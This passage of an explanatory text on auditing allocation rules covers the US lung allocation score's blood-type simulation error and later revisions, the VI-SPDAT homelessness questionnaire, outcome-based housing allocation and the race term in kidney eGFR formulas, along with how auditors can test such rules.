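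U = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

The first 25 is the weight, and the second sets how steep the curve is. A candidate whose expected survival is half the year gets 4.2 points, a sixth of the maximum, so most of the points go to people much closer to death.

Before March 2023, the network sorted candidates into classes and offered lungs to one class after another. Candidates with the donor's blood type generally came before those with a different but compatible type. The new score dropped this preference and used blood-type points to protect patients with few possible donors.

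### How a simulator replays the past

An allocation simulator replays a past period under a rule that nobody was using at the time. It needs a file of real donors and candidates, with the dates on which organs became available and on which patients joined the list or got sicker. The program takes the donors in order of date and goes through the same steps for each:

1. It removes the candidates who cannot medically take the organ.
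2. It scores and ranks the rest under the proposed rule.
3. It goes down the ranking and draws at random whether each hospital accepts, using odds that analysts have estimated from past offers.
4. It takes whoever accepts off the list and leaves the others to wait, get sicker or die.

Analysts then count the transplants, deaths and miles travelled in each group. Because the simulation uses random draws, they repeat the whole run and average the results. OPTN's summary of a lung committee meeting on 14 October 2025 describes 15 runs for each policy (OPTN, 2025). Some inputs have to be guessed, such as how a hospital would have answered an offer it never received.

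A simpler method, match-run analysis, skips most of these steps. Analysts take real match runs, re-sort the candidates by the proposed score and assume that each organ goes to the candidate in the same position as before. If the seventh candidate on the real list received a pair of lungs, the analysts assign them to whoever is seventh on the new list. This method uses hospitals' recent, real decisions, but it cannot show how hospitals would change their behaviour under the new rule.

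### The error in the blood-type forecast

Patients with blood type O can take lungs only from type O donors, who made up half of the 2,751 donors that OPTN used for its calculations. Type AB patients can take lungs from anyone. The original score gave points for blood type by the formula

B = 5 × (100^x − 1) / 99

where x is the share of donors whose blood type the patient cannot accept. Full marks would go to somebody who could accept no donor at all. Since x is 0.50 for type O and lower for every other type, nobody could earn more than 0.455 of the 5 points. Blood type had a nominal weight of 5 percent and could move a candidate's total by less than half of 1 percent.

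This was small when measured against the urgency curve. If a type O candidate was expected to survive the full year, an otherwise identical type A candidate would overtake them once the type A candidate's expected survival fell by about 38 days. Type A candidates can also accept type O lungs, so they competed for the only lungs that type O candidates could use.

The lung committee considered giving blood type more weight. But simulations in 2021 by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), the contractor that analyses the network's data, predicted that transplant rates for type O candidates would rise under every version of the new score. The committee concluded that extra points would give type O candidates too much priority over other candidates.

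The simulator did not consider blood type when it screened out candidates who could not take an organ. Simulated type O patients could therefore receive lungs from all 2,751 donors instead of 1,375, which doubled their supply, while type AB patients gained nothing. The predicted increase consisted of transplants between incompatible blood types, which would not happen in practice. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* makes clear that the live matching system screened for blood type correctly, so the error affected the committee's choice of points but did not cause anyone to be offered lungs of an incompatible blood type.

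Testing the simulator on a case with a known answer would have exposed the fault. For example, if the only donor is type A and the only candidate is type O, the correct number of transplants is zero. Analysts could also have counted the incompatible pairs in the simulator's output. There should be none, except those involving a few small children who can safely receive such lungs. Reading the forecast more closely was no substitute for these checks, because it showed more transplants for type O patients, as the designers intended. The forecast also appeared in a 2022 journal article that had to be corrected in 2024.

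### What the first three months showed

The committee had at least asked for transplant numbers by blood type in its monitoring plan. The first report came in July 2023, and OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* summarises it. The table adds figures from Swanner:

| | Three months before the score | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients removed from the list because they died or became too sick | 52 | 30 |
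| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient hospital, in nautical miles | 193 | 344 |

Total lung transplants rose by 15.9 percent, and far fewer patients died or became too sick for a transplant, so a report with only the totals would have described a success. The fall in transplants for type O patients, from 308 to 276, also understates their loss, because they made up about half of the waiting list in both periods and would have received about 357 transplants if they had kept their earlier share of the total.

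Deaths were falling, so they would have been a poor indicator of the problem. The severity of patients' illness at lung transplant was a clearer one. Type O patients were getting sicker while they waited: the blood types did not differ in urgency when patients joined the list, but type O recipients had significantly more urgency points at transplant than other recipients.

When SRTR staff investigated why the results contradicted their forecast, they found the missing screen. Comparing forecast and outcome group by group caught the error, but only after three months of transplants and another month of analysis. A threshold set in advance could have caught it sooner, but nobody had written down how large a drop would trigger a review. If the type O share fell as far in the first month as it did over the whole quarter, the drop would have been visible in about 260 transplants, and chance alone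 would produce a drop that large well under 1% of the time.

### The correction of September 2023

The committee kept the weight at 5 and changed the rating scale. The new formula divides each type's share of incompatible donors by the type O share, so that type O gets full marks, and uses a gentler curve:

B = 5 × (25^(x/0.5002) − 1) / 24

| Blood type | Donors the patient can accept | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
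|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 62% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 86% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A type A candidate now ranks above an otherwise identical type O candidate who is expected to live out the year only if the type A candidate's expected survival is about 194 days shorter. Previously, a difference of about 38 days was enough. With the mix of blood types on the list in 2023, the standard deviation of the blood-type points rose from about 0.19 to 2.2. The effective weight of blood type therefore grew more than tenfold, although its nominal weight stayed the same.

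Committee leaders had compared 11 rating scales. The committee rejected those that tied the type O points to the urgency of recent recipients, because it would have had to keep updating them. In the match-run analysis, a straight-line scale with the same maximum would have sent lungs a median of 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the scale the committee chose. Simply raising the weight of blood type tended to help type O patients less or harm other patients more.

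This time the committee had two kinds of forecast. A team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a repaired version of an older simulator, and SRTR re-sorted match runs from March to July 2023. The simulator relied on old data about which offers hospitals accept, and the match-run analysis assumed that hospitals would not change their behaviour. Both methods predicted that type O patients would be less ill by the time of their transplant, and because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The distance forecast was close to the outcome. OPTN measured a median of 417 nautical miles in the first three months, against the predicted 409. Transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6 percent.

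### How well the correction worked

A rise of 11.6 percent could partly reflect a change in donors or in the patients on the list. In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the correction from such changes. They compared 2,803 adults who were on the list between 10 March and 26 September 2023 with 2,759 who were on it in the 201 days after the correction (938 people were in both groups). They adjusted statistically for urgency, predicted survival after transplant, height, antibodies and transplant centre, to imitate a trial that assigned patients to one version of the score at random.

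Before the correction, type O candidates received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of similar type A candidates. Afterwards, their rate rose 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 47 percent), to 0.52 times the same baseline. No other blood type's rate changed significantly.

Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. They took the patients of the first period, gave them the transplant rates of the second and scaled the rates so that the total number of transplants stayed the same:

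| Estimated change with the corrected points | Type O | Type A | Type B | Type AB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | +57.8 | −48.5 | −9.5 | about 0 | 0 |
| Deaths, or removals for being too sick | −4.6 | +4.1 | +0.7 | about 0 | about 0 |

The method forces the total change in transplants to be zero, but it does not constrain total deaths, which came to about 105 with or without the error. On this estimate, the original error moved deaths from one blood type to another without adding any. Lyden and colleagues call the exercise exploratory because comparing two periods cannot fully separate the effect of the new points from other changes over time. They also work for SRTR, whose simulator contained the error, so an outside replication would be useful. OPTN's own unadjusted figures agree in direction with their estimate.

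The correction also narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter candidates, although the points for height had not changed. Fairly tall candidates (175 centimetres) received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of fairly short ones (160 centimetres) before the correction and 1.42 times the rate after it. When a score is a sum, changing how one attribute is scored changes how much all the others count. This side effect was welcome, but others might not be, so monitoring has to cover attributes that a revision doesn't change.

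OPTN had not set a standard for judging whether 0.52 was good enough. It had promised "more proportional access", and Lyden and colleagues point out that the score was never designed to equalise transplant rates, because urgency and survival can earn ten times as many points as blood type. By October 2025 patients of every blood type were getting transplants faster than before 2023, but type O patients had gained least. The committee proposed adjusting the blood-type points again, but the board told it to deal first with lungs that were bypassing the list.

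### Why the government wanted a change

In 2024 procurement organisations allocated about 15 percent of lungs out of sequence, a smaller share than for kidneys. HRSA observed that the practice had increased after the new score took effect, and explained that the score had made the list too hard to work through. In its summary of the committee's meeting on 30 October 2025, OPTN (2025) reports that the median number of different transplant programmes among the first 25 candidates had risen from about 8 to 15, and that bypasses were more frequent on lists with more programmes. A hospital gets an hour to answer for the first candidate and half an hour for each one after that, so reaching the twentieth can take around 11 hours.

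HRSA's best evidence was that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation a good deal, but not in the West, where it had changed little. The agency's representatives also told the committee that the policy had to bring the network into line with federal law, and that lawsuits were diverting money from patients.

Other facts fit this explanation less well. Most bypasses happened early in the list, before anyone had spent 11 hours on it. An HRSA representative cited research in which lungs allocated out of sequence tended to travel further, which is unexpected if procurement organisations were trying to avoid long journeys. A few organisations accounted for most of the cases. One organisation's representative said it had bypassed the list for five lungs that year, four times because the donor's family or hospital had set a time limit and once because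 a hospital had turned the lungs down late.

The rate of out-of-sequence lung allocation was also falling before anyone changed the score. OPTN (2025) reported in its summary of the 20 November board meeting that the rate was approaching its pre-2023 level. Closer attention from regulators probably explains the fall.

### Four days of modelling

The board asked on 7 November for a proposal by 20 November. The committee chose three new distance curves to simulate on 13 November and saw the results on 17 November. According to OPTN (2025), in its summary of that second meeting, the leading version of each looked like this:

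| Distance curve | Weight of placement efficiency | Programmes among the first 25 candidates | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current curve | 10% | 16 | – |
| Falls to half marks between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| Falls to quarter marks over the same range | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Full marks up to 100 nautical miles, quarter marks by 1,000 | 10% | 15 | Rising trend |

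Each version cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. The purpose of the exercise was to reduce bypasses, but the simulator could not predict whether any version would do so. When a committee member asked for such a forecast on 13 November, an attendee replied that nobody could model non-compliance because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour (OPTN, 2025). The committee had to use the number of programmes near the top of the list as a proxy. Even on that measure, a fall from 16 to 14 would undo only about a quarter of the increase since 2023.

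An SRTR representative warned that the change could backfire and increase bypasses. If short patients and those with type O blood lost access, their hospitals might look for other ways to get them lungs. The representative added that these disadvantages multiply in people who have more than one, and that short stature mostly affects women.

Twelve committee members voted to leave the score unchanged and monitor the trend for another three to six months, and the summary lists no votes for any other option. When members were asked which version they would choose if they had to, nine picked the quarter-marks curve with a weight of 15 percent and three abstained. Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt that version as an emergency action.

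### What the new distance curve does

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the new weights. Placement efficiency went from 10 to 15 percent, and every other weight shrank by a factor of 85/90. Waiting-list survival and post-transplant survival each fell from 25 to 23.61, the points for being a child from 20 to 18.89, and the maximum for blood type from 5 to 4.72. These look like small adjustments. The effect of the new curve is much larger, as the policy's own formulas show:

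| Distance in nautical miles | Old points, out of 10 | New points, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.83 | 14.70 |
| 200 | 8.71 | 12.98 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 8.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |

A candidate 400 miles from the donor used to lead one 1,000 miles away by 1.25 points and now leads by 9. If the board had raised the weight but kept the old curve, the lead would have been less than 2 points.

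Suppose the nearer of these two candidates can expect to live out the year, and the other differs only in distance and urgency. The distant candidate tied under the old score once their expected survival fell to about 275 days, but under the new score it has to fall to about 102 days. Nine points is also nearly twice the maximum for blood type, so distance can now easily cancel the 2023 correction for a type O patient who lives far from the donor.

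Such pairs may decide few transplants, and the simulations found only small changes in the totals. But the committee's vice chair warned on 13 November that changing rating scales could push the system back towards the fixed circles around donor hospitals that it used before. Much of the later argument overlooked the rating scales. The board's resolution specifies the new weight but not the new curve, and many patients sent a template letter in 2026 complaining that five points had been taken from medical need.

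### Objections in 2026

The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, 24 weeks after the emergency vote, and the public could comment until 3 July. In 2023, OPTN had held a two-week comment period before the board voted, and the correction was in force five days after the vote. Skipping prior comment in 2025 therefore saved no time. The 24-week wait was also about as long as the monitoring period the committee had asked for, so the board could have waited for those data without delaying the change for any patient.

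The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) strongly opposed the change. It argued that OPTN had not shown that the old weights caused the bypasses or that there was an emergency, and had not finished the modelling the committee wanted. It also pointed out that bypasses had increased for livers after February 2020 and for kidneys after March 2021, when those organs began to be shared more widely under rules that did not use composite scores. This is a good argument against blaming the composite score itself. But it also partly supports HRSA, because it suggests that wider sharing leads to more bypasses, and a steeper distance curve reduces sharing.

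Many of the comments under the web version of OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* repeat the template letter, so their number mostly reflects an organised campaign. Some individual comments raised new points. The director of a tissue-typing laboratory could find no modelling for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. A group for people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare disease that can destroy the lungs, explained that its members also bleed easily and need transfusions, which give them such antibodies. LifeLink of Georgia, a procurement organisation, accepted that the final decision was the board's but asked it to explain why it had not followed the committee's advice.

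When the comment period closed, the score had been in use for eight weeks. HRSA had told the committee that meaningful data would take about two months, so commenters had to rely on forecasts. The change expires after 12 months, in May 2027, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

### Alarms and reasons

OPTN's monitoring plan for the revision is much more detailed than the one for 2023. It includes monthly figures and fuller reports every three months, with transplants, deaths and bypasses broken down by blood type, height, antibodies, region and other characteristics. It also treats the months from August 2025, when awareness of bypasses increased, as a separate period. This is a strength because analysts who compared results under the new score only with those from 2024 would credit the score with a decline that had already happened.

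The plan has two gaps. First, it reports on one characteristic at a time, so a short woman with type O blood and many antibodies appears in three separate groups but never in the small group where her disadvantages compound. Second, it doesn't specify what result would lead OPTN to restore the old score. When a committee member asked whether the network could reverse the change if it harmed some group within two months, they were told it could withdraw the policy or adjust something else, but nobody said how much harm that would take.

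Choosing such a threshold is hard because deaths on the lung list are rare. In the study by Lyden and colleagues, about 95 adults died or became too sick for a transplant in each period of 201 days, or about 29 in two months. That number could vary by chance from about 18 to 40, so a rise of a third would fall within the normal range. Over six months the expected number is about 86, and chance could raise it to about 104. If the true rate rose by a fifth, an alarm set at 104 would go off only about half the time. OPTN would do better to set thresholds for measures that respond faster, such as each group's share of transplants and how ill its members are when they receive one. Those measures revealed the problem in 2023.

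A threshold also needs a purpose to test it against. For the 2023 correction, Swanner's proposal lists the alternatives, the forecasts for each and the reasons for rejecting them, so a later reader can check whether those reasons still hold. The record for 2025 is thinner. The board's summary gives its reasoning in one sentence, citing urgency, the worry that compliance might slip again once people stopped watching, and the effect on stalled plans to give other organs a similar score. The worry about compliance is a serious argument and would have given analysts a prediction to test, but the paper OPTN released for public comment omits it. That paper describes the committee's work and the option the board chose, but does not mention that the committee had recommended no change. In a letter in early 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) was still asking OPTN to clarify how the decision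 was made.

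## Auditing a rule in use

OPTN caught the blood-type error in the lung score because it was already monitoring a rule it had just introduced. Other rules run for years before anyone audits them, and the auditor has to work with whatever records exist. Four tests cover much of what an auditor can do:

| Test | Data it needs | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with an independent measure of need, group by group | Scores, group membership and a measure the score did not use, such as laboratory results | Bias that distorts the independent measure in the same way |
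| Score the same person twice | Two assessments close together, ideally by different staff | A mistake that recurs every time |
| Change one input and watch the rank | The formula and one record, real or invented | Bias already present in the other inputs |
| Rerun past allocations under another rule | Every claimant, every unit and the dates, often with predictions of how people would have fared | Wrong predictions, and changes in people's behaviour |

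Obermeyer and colleagues compared a program's scores with patients' chronic illnesses by group, and Dur and colleagues reran past allocations for Boston's schools. Changing only the cancer entry in the British liver score reveals its odd treatment of cancer. Scoring people twice matters a great deal when the inputs are answers to personal questions, as in homelessness services, and less when they are blood tests or home addresses, which come out much the same whoever records them.

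### A questionnaire for scarce housing

Los Angeles County had more than 69,000 homeless people in 2022 and only around 30,000 permanent housing units, according to *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022). In 2013, the county had begun using a questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), to decide who came first. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023), two consulting groups developed the questionnaire, and case managers read the questions aloud. More than 1,000 American communities came to use it.

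Answers to the questionnaire earned points, and the total indicated a type of help. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022), which covers the version for young people, reports that many communities treated a score of 8 to 17 as high risk. People in that range got priority for permanent supportive housing, which combines long-term rent assistance with intensive support from a case manager. The difference between a 7 and an 8 could therefore decide whether someone got priority for the most generous help available.

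In Los Angeles, case managers used the scores to decide which resource suited each person. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) points out that the weights and cutoffs were not based on data about how people fared after receiving help, and did not account for how often housing became available.

### Repeat scores and racial gaps

In *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, Brown, Cummings and colleagues (2018) examined records of 1,495 people who answered the questionnaire between 2014 and 2016. They found weaknesses in its reliability in everyday use, and total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. According to a summary by Homeless Hub (2018), the cause may be the questions, how staff used them or people's reluctance to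 disclose sensitive facts. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) adds that some answers may depend on who conducts the interview.

Small inconsistencies between interviews matter most near a cutoff. Suppose supportive housing requires a score of 8, and a person whose correct score is 8 is equally likely to get 7, 8 or 9 in each interview. They would then have a one-in-three chance of falling below the cutoff. Two matching scores would be only modest evidence that the score is correct, since someone who distrusts officials may hide the same illness both times.

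The evidence on race comes mainly from comparisons of average scores. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) covers four communities, including Multnomah County in Oregon. People of colour scored significantly lower on average than White people, who got priority for supportive housing. The National Alliance to End Homelessness counts at least three studies that found unintended racial disparities.

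A gap in average scores does not prove bias, because the groups may differ in need. To test for bias, an auditor has to take people from each group who have the same score and compare them on an independent measure. The help people receive distorts the most obvious measure, which is whether they become homeless again. Suppose that 60 percent of high scorers and 30 percent of low scorers would return to homelessness without help. If only the high scorers get housing, and it halves their risk, both groups return at 30 percent, and the score appears not to predict risk even though it was accurate.

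This problem weakens the finding that scores did not predict returns, especially because Brown and colleagues found that the type of housing people obtained was a stronger predictor. Other studies disagree about whether scores predict returns, and one found that the youth version did. Petry, Hill and colleagues used records on single adults from 16 communities to examine returns by both housing type and score, but they decline to call their work a formal test of validity.

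Records from before the interview, such as earlier hospital stays, would avoid the effect of housing. But they would have the same problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found with medical costs, because people who struggle to get treatment would look healthier than they are. An auditor could reasonably use both kinds of record and check whether the results agree.

OrgCode, one of the consulting groups behind the VI-SPDAT, announced in 2020 that it was starting to phase it out. By then researchers had questioned the tool's accuracy and its effect on racial equality. Communities across the country began to reconsider their tools in 2021, and the federal housing department started a project to help some of them design fairer ones.

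Los Angeles had already begun its own review with researchers at the University of Southern California. USC's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) says the project ran from March 2020 to May 2023 and aimed to recommend changes that would reduce bias and improve access for Black and Latino people, among other groups. HRAC's *Coordinated Entry Tool Assessment* reports that part of Oregon introduced a new tool in 2022, which researchers at Portland State University then evaluated. Such replacements need the same tests as the original, because a designer can bring groups' average scores closer together just by changing the weights, without making the neediest people in each group more likely to come first.

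### Reallocating households by predicted outcome

Another approach drops the vulnerability score and matches each household to the service that is likely to work best for it. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, tested this by rerunning past decisions. They used records from 75 agencies in one metropolitan area, which a follow-up by Kube (2023) identifies as St. Louis. They counted a household as returning if it asked for help again within two years of leaving, whether or not it received any. A regional hotline logged these requests, so a shortage of places could not make the return rate look lower than it was.

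The data covered 13,940 households and four services. Emergency shelters offer a bed immediately. Transitional housing offers up to two years in shared premises with intensive support, while rapid rehousing pays rent for up to two years without that support. Prevention gives short-term help to people about to lose their homes. The study left out permanent supportive housing because few households received it as their first service.

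A statistical model used 35 facts about each household, such as income and previous calls to the hotline, to estimate pᵢⱼ, the probability that household i would return after receiving service j. For each of 166 weeks between October 2009 and December 2012, software then reassigned that week's households to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each household and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Cⱼ for each service

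Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if household i gets service j and 0 otherwise, and Cⱼ is the number of places the service had actually filled that week. The reruns covered 10,043 households:

| Allocation | Predicted returns | Households with a lower risk | Same service as before | Households with a higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 2,855 | – | – | – |
| Lowest total of returns | 2,611 | 3,522 | 4,388 | 2,133 |
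| Lowest total, with no household's risk rising by more than 5 points | 2,644 | 2,619 | 5,746 | 1,678 |

Kube and colleagues calculate that the software's allocation yields a gain of 5.57 percent without adding places. They compare 2,611 households with the 2,765 that actually returned. Compared with the model's forecast for the actual decisions, the gain is 244 households, or 8.5 percent.

Swapping the services given to two households can reduce the expected number of returns. In an invented example, the first household has a 50 percent chance of returning after a stay in a shelter and a 38 percent chance after prevention. The second has a 28 percent chance after a shelter stay and a 25 percent chance after prevention. If the second household gets the only prevention place, the expected number of returns is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the first household gets it instead, the number falls to 0.38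 + 0.28 = 0.66. The differences match the averages in the study, where a move from shelter to prevention cut the predicted risk by 12 percentage points and a move the other way raised it by 3.

The 21 percent of households that would lose were often families still in their own homes. Among those at imminent risk of losing their housing, 36 percent would get a worse service and only 5 percent a better one. Among those already homeless on arrival, 80 percent would gain and 10 percent would lose. Households that would lose had an average of 1.4 children and a monthly income of 2,009 dollars, compared with 0.5 children and 872 dollars for those that would gain. Kube and colleagues had not expected an efficient allocation to favour the more vulnerable.

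The small rise in predicted risk probably understates what some of these families would lose. The prediction target measures only whether a family later asks for help again, so it leaves out the miserable few weeks or months that parents and children spend in a shelter when they don't get help to stay at home.

Capping each household's increase in risk at 5 points gives up little of the gain. But the cap means using the old allocation as the fair starting point, so it protects households that did well under the old system, whether or not their advantage was justified.

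The estimates also have weaknesses that more computing would not fix. Caseworkers did not assign services at random, and they may have sent people to shelters for reasons missing from the records. The same model chose the new allocation and predicted its results. Software that picks the lowest of several uncertain predictions tends to pick ones that are too low by chance, so the real gain would probably be smaller than predicted. The providers in the study served eligible households in order of arrival, so the comparison cannot show whether predictions would do better than the VI-SPDAT. Kube and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and leave disparities between groups to later research. Kube's follow-up turns the predictions into priority rules for groups of households, which caseworkers could apply and auditors could read more easily.

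### How people judge the trade-off

Housing help, like livers and cash aid, can go to those who need it most or to those who would benefit most. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues asked non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk which homeless households should get limited housing help. Some participants consistently favoured the more vulnerable household, and others the better outcome. A third group favoured the more vulnerable household until they saw an algorithm's predictions of outcomes, and then switched.

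If caseworkers react the same way, an agency could change its priorities just by adding a predicted outcome to their screens. The written policy would stay the same, so an auditor would have to compare decisions made before and after the screens changed. The participants were not caseworkers, though, and people who do this work every day may have firmer views.

### The race term in the kidney formula

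An auditor can change one input to a rule and see how the result changes, without any data on outcomes. This test immediately reveals a fault that delayed kidney transplants for Black Americans for more than twenty years.

Doctors can't easily measure how well kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from creatinine, a waste product, along with the patient's age and sex. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower figure means worse kidney function. From 1999 the standard formulas also applied a multiplier to the result for Black patients. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace this multiplier to the claim, which they call a misconception, that Black people have more muscle on average.

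A patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR is 20 or less. The table shows how far a Black patient's eGFR without the race term had to fall before the official estimate, which included the race term, reached 20. The last column is calculated for a patient whose eGFR falls by 2 points a year.

| Formula | Increase for Black patients | Estimate without the race term when waiting time began | Delay |
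|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD, from 1999 | 21% | 16.5 | 1.7 years |
| CKD-EPI, based on creatinine | 16% | 17.2 | 1.4 years |
| CKD-EPI, based on creatinine and a second substance | 8% | 18.5 | 0.7 years |

For example, a patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would qualify at once if the doctor entered "not Black". If the doctor entered "Black", the 16 percent adjustment would raise the estimate to 20.9, and the patient would not yet accrue waiting time. The delay is longer when the estimate falls more slowly, and a loss of 1 point a year would double every figure in the last column.

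An auditor who tested only the allocation rule would have found nothing, because the rule compared candidates by their waiting time and not directly by this estimate. The waiting time already contained the delay, so changing a candidate's recorded race at that stage would not have changed their rank. An audit also has to test the formulas that produce a rule's inputs.

The race term was also visible to patients. Craig Merritt, a patient whom Durham interviewed for The Markup, saw it on his own laboratory reports and wondered why he had "Black kidneys". Durham's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) recounts that doctors told him this was just how the calculation worked. Medical students learned the adjustment as fact, and one doctor recalls that students who objected failed their classes. The test would have shown how large the effect was, but someone in authority still had to judge it wrong.

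Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the race term in 2017, and a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended in 2021 that everyone do the same. OPTN banned race-based estimates for its purposes from 27 July 2022. Medicine still uses other race adjustments. Durham reports that a common breathing test lowers the expected lung capacity of Black patients by 10 to 15 percent, which makes it harder for them to get on the waiting list for a lung.

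### What the credited time restored

The ban helped future patients but did not change the waiting time of those already on the list. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) therefore required every kidney programme to look for old test results. From 5 January 2023, a Black candidate could claim waiting time back to the date of an estimate that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it. Programmes had until 3 January 2024 to check their lists, apply for the credits and notify patients.

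HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received waiting-time credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. It summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues that compared transplant rates before and after the policy. When the policy began, the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined gradually at the same pace.

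The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) quotes an outside expert who takes this to suggest that the policy did not harm people of other races. That is probably true of the group as a whole, but a credit reorders the list without adding kidneys. Black patients made up 31 percent of the candidates in the study. With a fixed supply, their gain would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the other 69 percent. Transplants were increasing at the time, which may have offset that loss.

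The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that 7,484 of the credited candidates received a kidney during the study. Many would have received one eventually without the credit, so the credit did not cause all of these transplants. At two Philadelphia hospitals, 405 patients got credit, and 122 of them had received transplants by the time Durham wrote. The doctor in charge told Durham that they might otherwise have waited another year or two.

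Because of the credit, some people received a kidney within months or days of being notified. Jazmin Evans had spent four years on dialysis when she learned of the policy in a letter in March 2023. The credit brought her total waiting time to about eight years, and she received a kidney that July. Merritt received his transplant three days after a hospital told him that his credited time had doubled. By then he had been on dialysis for five years and had lost a kidney to cancer.

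A credit can restore a patient's place in the queue but not undo years spent on dialysis or help patients who died before receiving it. Durham found that no database tracks how many Black patients died because of the race term, either before joining the list or while on it. The policy also excludes people whose doctors never referred them, because it covers only registered candidates.

Even among registered candidates, fewer than one in three Black patients received a credit. Some had never qualified for one, for instance because they discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had lost the proof. Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 Black patients whom one large Chicago hospital had to check:

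| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying test results in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Had already left the list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Another clinic or a commercial laboratory often holds a patient's old results. Jesse Schold studied the first year of credits nationally and found that the share of candidates who received them varied between hospitals. In *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026), Schold suggests that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to their old results. If so, the credits, which were meant to remedy an unfair rule, have favoured the better-off among the patients that rule harmed.

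OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee tried to make the searches more consistent by proposing that each hospital write down which sources it will search and tell every candidate what it found (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). The committee chose not to impose a standard list because hospitals differ in size and resources. It also wanted hospitals to notify everyone who had joined the waiting list since 4 January 2024. Several other OPTN committees objected to the workload, but the Patient Affairs Committee did not. A written list of sources would at least let an auditor distinguish a patient who never qualified from one whose hospital did not search thoroughly.

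### Decisions after the ranking

A fair ranking can still lead to unequal treatment, because people make further decisions before anyone receives anything. In Los Angeles, case managers choose a type of housing after they see the score. When a donated organ is offered to a candidate, a doctor at the transplant centre accepts or declines it on the candidate's behalf.

Adam, Bermea and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transplantation*, studied doctors' decisions to accept or decline offers of hearts, livers and lungs, using data on more than 160,000 candidates from 2010 to 2020. Compared with similar White candidates, Black candidates had 7 percent lower odds of having an offer accepted for livers and 20 percent lower odds for lungs (MIT, 2025). For all three organs, doctors were more likely to accept when the donor and candidate were of the same race, and candidates whose doctors declined an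 offer survived for less time.

A modest difference at each offer can add up. Suppose doctors accept 10 percent of lung offers for White candidates, and the odds of acceptance are 20 percent lower for Black candidates, which gives a rate of about 8.2 percent. After ten such offers, 65 percent of the White candidates would have a transplant, against 57 percent of the Black candidates, although both groups had the same scores and received the same offers.

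The study does not establish that doctors are prejudiced. Adam told MIT that medical conditions missing from the analysis might be more common among Black patients and might justify some refusals. The study also found that the scores then in use for livers and lungs did not account for clinical factors that made Black patients harder to match. A better score could account for some of these factors, as the current lung score does by giving points to patients whose antibodies rule out most donors.

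None of the four tests would reveal this gap if the auditor applied them only to the score. The scores could match medical need equally well in both groups and be the same when recalculated. Changing a candidate's race would not change their rank, because race is not an input. A rerun of past allocations also covers acceptance, since the simulator has to estimate whether each hospital would accept an offer. But if its acceptance odds leave out race, the gap disappears from the results, and if they include race, the simulator reproduces the gap under every rule and makes it look fixed.

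An auditor looking for the gap needs a record of every offer, including the organ's quality, the candidate's condition and the reason for each refusal. The auditor can then compare candidates whose doctors considered organs of similar quality to see whether race still made a difference. The records also need checking, because the "open offers" that HRSA described leave false refusals in them.

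## Inferring a rule's values from its allocations

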